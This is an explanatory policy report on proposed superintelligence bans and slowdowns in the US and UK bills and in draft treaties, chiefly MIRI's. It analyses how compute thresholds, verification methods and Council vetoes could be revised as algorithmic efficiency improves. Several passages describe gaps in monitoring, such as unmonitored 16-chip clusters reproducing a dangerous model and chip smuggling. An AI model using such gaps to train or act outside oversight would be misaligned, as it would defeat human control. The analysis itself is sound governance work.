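# Whether a treaty banning superintelligence can be revised as understanding improves, and what a temporary slowdown would gain

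## What a ban and a slowdown would each restrict

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would be substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it. A growing number of scientists, legislators and campaigners want governments to ban it, by national law and eventually by treaty, arguing that nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under human control. Others, including the heads of some of these companies, would rather slow AI development temporarily. Both groups have to base their rules on current knowledge, which will change.

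### The target and the means of checking

A ban on superintelligence would forbid something that companies are still working towards and would in principle leave other AI alone. A slowdown would restrict the models that companies are training now at the frontier, meaning the most capable general AI at a given time. In practice, this distinction is hard to maintain, because nobody can inspect a superintelligence until somebody has built one, and by then a ban is too late. Drafters therefore cover earlier stages of development, so the ban starts to restrict frontier AI as well.

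The existing texts also disagree on what to restrict. The preamble to the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* by the newsletter writer thezvi. A bill before the US Congress sets a lower bar. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, and also any AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that this is too broad because, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A British bill leaves intelligence out of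 its definition. Its test, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), is whether a system could seriously damage national security through its capability to displace, subvert or get round the human authorities. A system of modest general ability could meet that test if it were good enough at disabling the state.

Since capability is hard to measure in advance, the US bill also relies on something a regulator can count, the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers train a model by running large quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, all of which is arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total over a training run is the model's training computation. This total measures how much work went into a model, and only indirectly what the model can do. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation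 above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The US bill sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of a leading AI chip of 2022, would need more than 300 years to reach that total. Ten thousand such chips running continuously at full speed would need under twelve days.

Those thousands of chips are also why campaigners think a ban could be enforced. Andrea Miotti, founder of ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the British bill, proposes a coalition of states with no global regulator. Miotti's article for the broadcaster LBC, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, proposes using the West's leverage over chips and computing power to verify the ban, which means checking that the parties keep it. That leverage has gaps. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports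 that US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, for suspected chip smuggling. On 16 November 2026 the department issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Control over supply also differs from verification, because it limits who can train a large model but does not let an inspector see what a chip's owner is computing on it.

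### Permanent bans, conditional bans, pauses and slowdowns

A ban is a rule against developing superintelligence that lasts until somebody lifts it. Only some bans state conditions for lifting them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. Their press statement, quoted in the hostile RedState article *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), says the Act would "permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI". Congress could reverse the ban, as Landes (2026) points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, but only by passing another law.

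The Statement on Superintelligence proposes a ban that could later be lifted. Its one-sentence demand is for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before" there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale technological risks, organised the letter, and its website shows 71,390 signatures. The signatories hold unusually varied political views. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists both the AI pioneer Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

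The Statement calls for a conditional ban, since a permanent one would not need a clause about lifting it. Its wording is stricter than many paraphrases of it. "Not lifted before" sets a minimum: the ban cannot end while either condition is unmet, but it need not end once both are met. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the Statement, describes it in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* as a call to prohibit superintelligence "until" there is scientific consensus and public consent. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, departs further from the text in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, writing that the signatories argued that work should be "paused" until then. "Until" means that development may resume as soon as both conditions hold. A treaty drafter would have to choose between the two readings, and would also have to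 name somebody to decide when a consensus exists, because the Statement names nobody.

A pause is a complete stop to a defined activity for a limited time. Companies can pause voluntarily, as OpenAI did with some of its training in 2026. The Sanders–Casar bill would impose a pause by law, alongside its permanent ban, and the pause would cover a much wider class of systems than the ban. According to The Standard, it would stop the training, modification and fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) of every system above the 10²⁵ threshold, and bar developers from deploying any they had not yet released. The pause has no end date and would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. The government can meet that condition by its own efforts, while the Statement's conditions depend on what scientists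 and the public come to think.

A slowdown lets AI development continue at a deliberately lower speed for a limited time. Its advocates in 2026 call it "pacing", a word that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, helped to spread. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, as the first US bill to deal with pacing directly. The draft would allow CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, to hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or bounds on what goes into development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim reads as a power to forbid fully automated AI research. Any slowdown under the draft would depend on how CAISI chose to use these powers. CAISI is small for such a task. *UK's Burnham warns the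 world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) puts its funding at about $10 million a year, around an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

Not all supporters of a ban see a slowdown as progress. Miotti thinks slowing the development of superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction, because superintelligence would still be built. He would ban it and let other AI development continue at full speed. His objection holds if nobody uses the extra time, but it is weaker if that time produces better safety methods or better law. He does not address whether it would.

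### Where the politics stood in December 2026

No treaty prohibits superintelligence, though researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, have drafted one. The national bills and international understandings of autumn 2026 do not require any state or company to stop or slow its development of superintelligence.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. It would ban superintelligence at home, let the government monitor and restrict "precursors" (resources and inputs that could contribute to building it) and commit the country to seeking an international prohibition. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That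 refusal probably means the bill won't pass for now, because private member's bills like this one rarely become law without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much beyond its second reading, the first full debate, which Parliament had scheduled for 13 November.

The Sanders and Casar bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress will be friendlier. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate after the November elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. The obstacle is President Trump, who opposes binding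 AI regulation. Overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Even if every Democrat voted for a ban, an override would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives, and the SAFE draft has one Republican backer so far.

The administration instead has an accord that Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September. On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls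 the accord "nonbinding", and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Meeting the deadlines would not limit what a company trains or how fast it does so.

The White House calls its talks with China a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the administration uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* explains. The Chinese foreign ministry calls the talks the China-US AI Dialogue. In September the two presidents agreed to hold the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. The Chinese state agency Xinhua,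 as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi Jinping spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. The understanding Bessent described covers how armed forces use AI and does not restrict the building of more capable systems. At the same gathering Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had told reporters beforehand that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

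Other governments have only made declarations. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared at the United Nations that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the declaration but asked for enforceable rules. Burnham hopes that the G20 will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four proposed guardrails, which cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. They do not include a ban on superintelligence.

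### Two questions that depend on each other

No treaty is in force, so drafters can still decide how firmly to fix its terms and whether to seek a slowdown first. Those decisions depend partly on whether governments can do a good job of revising the restrictions they write now, and whether a limited amount of extra time would help them write better rules.

A slowdown before signing is more useful when the treaty will be hard to revise, as the 10²⁵ threshold shows. Under the House bill, the head of the new department would adjust the figure annually, so a badly chosen number might do harm for a year or so before somebody corrected it. If a treaty set the number and changing it required every party's consent, a mistake could last as long as any one state benefited from it. Negotiators would then have much better reason to slow development and study the matter before they signed.

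Extra time helps little if nobody can put what researchers learn into the rules. This is a practical worry because lawmaking is slow. Most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim calls its biggest problem. A slowdown could cover such a delay, but only if the rules that follow reflect what people learned in the meantime. And if researchers learned very little during a slowdown, the main users of an easy revision procedure might be the governments and companies that wanted looser limits.

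## Which parts of a superintelligence treaty would be open to change

Researchers have written several draft treaties on superintelligence that include clauses on revision. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The team offers the text as an illustration and describes many of its numbers as guesses that need further study.

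### Five layers of a treaty

A treaty has several layers, and each can follow its own rule for change. The purpose is to prevent a particular harm, and the core prohibition covers the conduct the parties give up to prevent it. Definitions and numerical limits let an inspector apply the prohibition to a particular training run. The remaining layers are the verification methods and the rules of decision, the latter of which set who may change any part of the treaty and by what vote.

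One layer of the treaty can therefore stay fixed while another changes. Parties could keep a ban on superintelligence for decades while lowering its compute threshold many times, or they could keep the threshold and replace human inspectors with monitoring devices.

Under the MIRI draft, two institutions make these decisions. The Executive Council governs the agreement and starts with two members, the United States and China. The Coalition Technical Body, a staff of specialists under a Director-General, runs the agreement day to day.

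| Layer | Place in the MIRI draft | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preamble and Article I | The Council, by consensus |
| Core prohibition | Article I | The Council, by consensus |
| Definitions and numerical limits | Articles II, IV, V and VIII | The technical body, unless a Council member vetoes the change |
| Verification methods | Articles V to VII, IX and X | The technical body, unless a Council member vetoes the change |
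| Rules of decision | Articles III and XIV | The Council, by consensus |

### The ban and the numbers that give it effect

Under Article I, each party agrees not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means" and not to permit activities that materially advance towards it. The article makes no exception for a superintelligence shown to be safe. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, but the draft exempts no article from amendment, so the Council could rewrite even Article I.

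Article II defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the article presumes that anyone who breaks the numerical training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. When the technical body changes those limits, it changes what the core prohibition in Article I covers in practice, even though the wording of Article I stays the same.

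Article IV bans training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that level by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues. One was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People may keep using these models but may not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer may train a new model under supervision. The developer must first report the run, give the technical body its code and access to its data, and then get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Developers do not have to report runs below 10²².

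Article IV also allows exemptions. The technical body may authorise activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as safety evaluations or medical technology, even if they involve a training run above 10²⁴. The ban on large training runs can therefore be relaxed case by case without changing the threshold.

A limit on computation would not hold for long if researchers kept finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so Article VIII also restricts research. It covers work that would bring general-purpose AI materially closer to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. A Research Controls division within the technical body sorts this work into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited research. The division can revise both categories when conditions change or when a researcher, company or government asks.

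Those categories have already changed between drafts. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. It restricted all research into types of AI other than machine learning, along with any improvement to the methods behind frontier models. The November draft restricts other types of AI only where the work would materially advance towards superintelligence or weaken verification, and it expressly permits work on specific applications such as drug discovery. The wording changed this much before any government had negotiated over it, so the parties should expect to revise it often.

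Under Article XIII, the technical body may test models from declared training runs, and the results inform decisions about whether to revise the limits on training, chips and research. No test result changes a limit automatically. An official has to judge that the result matters and then propose a new figure. The tests don't cover models trained with less than 10²² operations, because developers don't have to declare them.

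Verification methods can change by the same simple route as the numbers. Article VII lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and devices built into the chips, and lets the technical body update the list. For now, the draft requires owners to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2022, in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues think that secure monitoring devices inside the chips could take two to five years to develop. Owners might then be able to keep their chips elsewhere, easing the burden on them without weakening the ban. But if the technical body concludes that its methods no longer give enough assurance about some chips, the owners must switch those chips off.

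### How the veto in Article III works

The draft treaty has two routes for making technical changes, which are changes to numbers, lists or procedures that do not need an amendment. Silence counts as consent under only one of them.

Ordinarily, the technical body makes the change, and it stands unless a Council member vetoes it. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide from May 2026, also describes the procedure this way. The legal text is less clear, because Article III has the technical body "propose" changes while Article IV allows it to "modify" the thresholds. Article III also sets no deadline for a veto, so a member could apparently strike down a limit months after it took effect.

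Where "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General alone may immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of an unmonitored chip cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Because the Council's silence counts as refusal here, an urgent change needs more active support to remain in force than a routine one.

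It is unclear whether a member could veto an urgent change during those thirty days. Each member has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but under the clause on urgent changes, such changes "remain in effect for thirty days". If the general veto applies from the first day, the emergency power works only when neither government objects. The Council appoints the Director-General by consensus for a four-year term, and the draft provides no deputy, so a deadlock over the appointment would leave nobody able to make urgent changes.

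The technical body can raise the limits as well as lower them. Nothing in Articles III or IV prevents this, and according to the commentary the body would adjust the thresholds "however merited". The urgent route is better suited to lowering limits, because a delay in permitting larger training runs seems unlikely to endanger anyone's security. A government that wanted a stronger model for cyber defence might still argue that it would.

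Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule makes their agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax it. That is true, but either government can just as easily veto a stricter limit. The rule protects whichever limit is in force, and a fixed numerical limit becomes more permissive as training methods improve.

The draft is also inconsistent about how the research restrictions can be changed. Article VIII requires changes to follow the Article III procedure, but Article III omits Article VIII from its list for ordinary technical changes. The earlier version included it, so the omission looks like a mistake. In a real treaty, a government that disliked a new research restriction could use the omission to argue that the restriction required an amendment.

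### First case: a dangerous model below the limit

Suppose the technical body tests a new model and finds that it can seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The developer trained it with 5 × 10²³ operations, half the banned level and fifty times the level at which monitoring starts. The run was legal, and an American and a Chinese inspector both approved it.

Article IV allows the technical body to pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. The Director-General can then use the urgent route to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to, say, 10²³. The United States and China must both approve the new figure within thirty days.

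Suppose the developer is American and Washington refuses. The limit returns to 10²⁴, and Washington can also veto the pause. But American companies would still need a Chinese inspector's signature for every run above 10²². Beijing could withhold it each time, and Washington could do the same to Chinese developers. The result might be a stricter limit than the one Washington rejected, but it would last only while both sides kept refusing, and they could end it by agreeing to approve each other's runs. A developer in a third country would need both signatures and would have no part in that agreement.

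These signatures make a stalled vote less dangerous, but they protect only against runs that developers declare. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and so about one year to perform 5 × 10²³. A cluster of that size is just small enough to stay outside a monitored facility. Somebody who learned how to reproduce the dangerous model could therefore do so illegally in about a year, on hardware that no inspector watches. Cutting the permitted cluster to 8 chips, which the commentary mentions as a possible revision, would double the time to two years. But either government could block that change, and an inspector's signature could not substitute for it.

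The model also still exists, because a lower threshold restricts future training but does not remove a model that a developer has already finished. If the model falls short of superintelligence, Article I does not forbid its use, and the draft gives the technical body no explicit power to withdraw or delete it. Scher and colleagues accept that their framework concentrates on training, and that controlling what people do with finished models would take more invasive measures. They propose stopping development before anyone trains a dangerous system. In this case the parties have learned too late that their limit was too high, and revising it can only prevent the next such model.

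### Second case: a claim to have solved alignment

Suppose that, some years into the agreement, researchers announce a general solution to alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. No article requires anyone to respond. The technical body tests models to adjust the limits, but it has no stated duty to judge whether a safety method works. The drafters suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions in the accompanying paper, but these would bind nobody.

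The researchers would probably want to try their method on a more capable model. If the run exceeds 10²² operations, they may use only techniques on the technical body's list. The body would have to add the new method first, and either government could veto the addition. Both inspectors would then have to approve the run. For a run above 10²⁴ operations, the team would need an exemption from the technical body, which either government could also veto. If the method also made models much more capable, it might count as restricted research under Article VIII, and the Research Controls division could then prohibit it.

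If the tests went well, the technical body could raise the training threshold for everyone, but how far is uncertain. Article XIV allows definitions and methods to be revised through technical changes but requires an amendment for "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of the articles. Raising the threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ looks like an adjustment. Raising it to 10³⁰ would keep the ban in place, but no training run would be large enough to violate it. The draft does not specify where an adjustment becomes a fundamental revision, and it names no court to decide. Two members can each block either kind of change, so the main difference is that a technical change stands if a government does nothing, while an amendment needs both to agree.

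Changing the thresholds would not make it legal to build a superintelligence. Article II defines superintelligence by what a system could do, so a perfectly aligned one would still be banned because it could destroy humanity if it tried. To permit one, the Council would have to amend Article I or end the agreement, and both governments would have to agree to either step. Either government could refuse because it doubted the science or expected its rival to build the system first. The draft would not require it to give a reason or to vote by any date.

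In the first case, the parties need to act within days on evidence that a few specialists can check. In the second, they have more time but need a trusted judgement on a scientific claim, and the draft doesn't say who should make it. Negotiators who wanted to keep most of the MIRI text could require a panel of scientists to report on such claims and leave the decision with the Council.

### Parties outside the Council

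MIRI hopes that nearly every country will join the treaty, but only Council members vote on amendments. Under Article XIV, the Council sends proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them. An amendment takes effect once the Council reaches consensus.

Britain or India could therefore sign an agreement that bans training above 10²⁴ and later be bound by a much lower limit, or see the United States and China agree to permit superintelligence. It could object at the review conference, which the Council must call every three years to assess how the agreement is working. All parties are invited, but the draft gives the conference no power to decide anything. The remaining option is to withdraw, but under the draft a country that withdrew would lose its large chip clusters.

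Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power by arguing that the United States and China lead in AI, that no agreement would work without them, and that a treaty adapts fastest when few parties have to approve a change. The Council may admit more members, but under the draft's rules each new member would gain a veto over amendments and every technical change. Fairer representation would therefore slow down technical changes, which are the ones that most need to be made quickly.

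The earlier version avoided that trade-off by setting different voting rules for different layers. If Anyone Builds It proposed a Council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. The Council would seek consensus on a technical change for 24 hours and then decide by majority. With the minimum ten members present, six votes would be enough. An amendment would fail if any party to the treaty rejected it.

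In the first case above, that Council could have lowered the training limit over American objections. In the second, any one of perhaps 190 states could have kept the ban on superintelligence in place. This version separates the layers more clearly and gives smaller countries a say, but neither of the two leading AI powers is likely to sign a treaty that lets other countries outvote it on limits. The November draft gives them the control they would probably demand, but removes much of the difference between changing a number and changing the treaty.

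### Two other designs

An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), calls for more frequent reviews of its limits. It also proposed a ban above 10²⁴ operations, with national regulation starting at 10²¹. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which, according to the accompanying summary, are expected to need lowering as methods improve. The two drafts count operations differently, though. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while the MIRI draft converts them to 16-bit equivalents if that gives a higher total. A treaty would have to define the unit as carefully as the limit, because the same run could be legal under one draft and illegal under the other.

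A yearly review would not necessarily change thresholds faster than MIRI's review every three years, because MIRI's technical body can change a threshold at any time and its conference only reviews the results. Miotti's draft gives the power to adjust thresholds to an international agency, but the parties only promise to negotiate its creation. Until the agency exists, they would have to meet but would have no stated voting rule for changing thresholds. The draft also has no amendment clause.

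Miotti's text does better than MIRI's on some points. Besides the compute threshold, it bans the development and use of "highly dangerous" AI of any size. In the first case, governments could act against the finished model without waiting for a new limit, though each would have to decide for itself what "highly dangerous" means. In the second case, the agency may lift the 10²⁴ ban if it acquires "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. However, a separate clause prohibits both outright, and the agency has no stated power to lift that prohibition.

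In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals whose thresholds for regulation differed by up to a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Some of the researchers they cite want revisions every couple of months. They also note that the EU's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order and a vetoed Californian bill each left revision to a single authority, as the Sanders–Casar bill does.

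Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would not start with a ban. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models, information security and management to audits. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, to which two of the three authors belong, wants the treaty to cover military as well as civilian models and thinks both the United States and China would have to join for it to be effective.

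Such a treaty could respond to new knowledge without much change to its text. The institutes could order a pause if an audit found dangerous abilities in a model above the threshold, and they could stop ordering pauses if researchers solved alignment, without anyone having to amend a prohibition. The institutes would have to make the difficult judgements about what the tests show, instead of leaving them to be settled under the treaty's revision rules.

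Those tests are weak support for such decisions. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter a model's results, and that the British institute does not think its evaluations can certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who points out that a model which passes a test of dangerous knowledge may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. The institutes would often face evidence that proves neither danger nor safety. Under the conditional treaty, development would continue while they argued over that evidence, whereas under the MIRI draft, large training runs would remain banned until somebody persuaded both governments to allow them.

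## Why a fixed technical limit changes in effect over time

The argument for revising a compute limit over time is that computation is only a stand-in for danger, and the amount needed to reach a dangerous ability changes as methods improve. A fixed limit will therefore become too weak, or may turn out to be too strict. How much this matters depends on how fast methods improve, and researchers disagree widely about that.

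### Computation as a stand-in for danger

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They set their ban at 10²⁴ operations, below the level at which they expect danger from 2025 methods, to leave room for methods to improve. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds on similar grounds. There may be no other workable measure until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well.

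Training compute is a loose measure of a model's capability, even at a single moment. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two models scored in the same range, but Claude seems to have needed far less computation, according to estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 analysis from MIRI. Methods had not improved that much in a week, so the gap reflects one company's greater efficiency. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, but Scholefield and colleagues point out that this is an observed pattern, not a law of nature. They describe a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for models that deserve a closer look. A ban relies more heavily on the threshold, because it stops the run before anybody can examine the model.

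### How a fixed cap weakens

Suppose algorithmic progress (better methods) divides the computation needed for a given capability by g each year. After t years, a run at a cap of C operations would produce a model as capable as a run of C × gᵗ operations would have produced at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to C / gᵗ.

To keep the same effect, MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations must fall to about 3 × 10²³ after one year and to 10²² after 4.2 years if g is 3. It must reach 10²² after 2.6 years if g is 6 and after 1.1 years if g is 60. If the parties leave the cap at 10²⁴ for that long, a legal run will produce what would have taken 10²⁶ operations when they signed.

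The MIRI draft's reporting limit is 10²². Once the cap has to fall that far, somebody could reach the forbidden capability without having to report it. The largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100 chips, could then reach it in about a week, when it would have taken two years at the start of the treaty.

The permitted cluster would therefore have to shrink as well. At g = 3 it would fall from 16 chips to one in two and a half years, and at g = 60 it would do so in about eight months. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try. Cheating would also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the growth in computation per dollar at a factor of about 1.3 a year, so at g = 3 the cost of an illegal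 run would fall almost fourfold each year.

### How fast methods improve

The most widely used value of g, 3, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and several colleagues. The study compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's finding that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That implies a g of about 1.8 to 6.3, close to the range of 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The study covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data.

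Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6 by another method. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training computation) + b

where k is the capability that extra computation buys and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three families of Llama models from the company Meta, because models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to dividing the computation needed by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

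The result depends heavily on k, which is based on only twelve models. The two older Llama families give g values of 5 and 4, while the newest gives 20, and the researchers do not know why. Their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also uses a figure near 6, based on training efficiency that doubles every four and a half months.

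The figure of 60 comes from MIRI, which looked at models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, MIRI traced the smallest amount of computation any developer had used to reach that score, and how fast this minimum fell. The median g was 16 and the weighted average was about 60, but the values for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000. A critic in the comments took this spread as proof that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two wastefully trained models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, had inflated the result. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Developers may also have tuned later models to do well on the benchmarks, which would exaggerate the progress.

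| Estimate | Period or basis | g | Range | Years until a cap of 10²⁴ must fall to 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 2012–2023, pre-training | 3 | 1.5–64, with updated data | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 | 2.6 |
| MIRI, median | 2023–2025, catch-up | 16 | – | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025, catch-up | 60 | – | 1.1 |
| MIRI, overall judgement | Own data and earlier studies | 20 | 2–200 | 1.5 |

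Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these studies and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. At 10, the cap would have to reach 10²² in two years. Across that range, the time runs from 14 months to more than six and a half years, which is too wide a spread for negotiators to write a reliable timetable.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figures describe catch-up, or how quickly developers find ways to reproduce an existing ability with less computation. Catch-up may outpace progress at the frontier, because latecomers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the output of existing models, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger one's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. Distillation does not by itself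 produce a model better than the one it copies. Under a treaty, the high catch-up rates would therefore apply to reproducing the best models that existed when it began, and progress beyond them would probably be slower.

### Whether progress would continue under a cap

All these rates come from years when companies could research what they liked and train ever larger models. A cap would stop training runs from growing, which might reduce g.

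In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replaced the newer components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more computation it then needed. Ho's 2024 figures imply that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after including improvements they had not tested themselves. They attribute most of the difference to a few changes that improve efficiency more in larger training runs. The biggest was the move from LSTMs, an older neural network design, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, transformers were 6.3 times more efficient than LSTMs at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

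If most progress came from scaling up a few inventions, much of it would stop once training runs could no longer grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that gains independent of scale were about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 9% a year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ would need to fall to 10²² only after about fifty years.

That is too optimistic a basis for a treaty. The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from there to 10²³, which is still below the MIRI cap. They did not test better training data, which Epoch AI considers a major source of progress, and they left out later stages of training. Epoch AI also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers under a long-term limit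 on computation might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Progress under a cap would probably be slower than the high catch-up rates but faster than 9% a year. The treaty's technical staff would have to measure it from the runs they supervise.

### Changes that a training cap does not count

A cap on training computation does not cover the computation used to run a finished model. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, so users can get better results by using more computation. According to Epoch AI, the first such models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) therefore proposes that regulators consider both kinds of computation. This gap might be manageable. In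 *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that if dangerous results required a lot of computation, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those.

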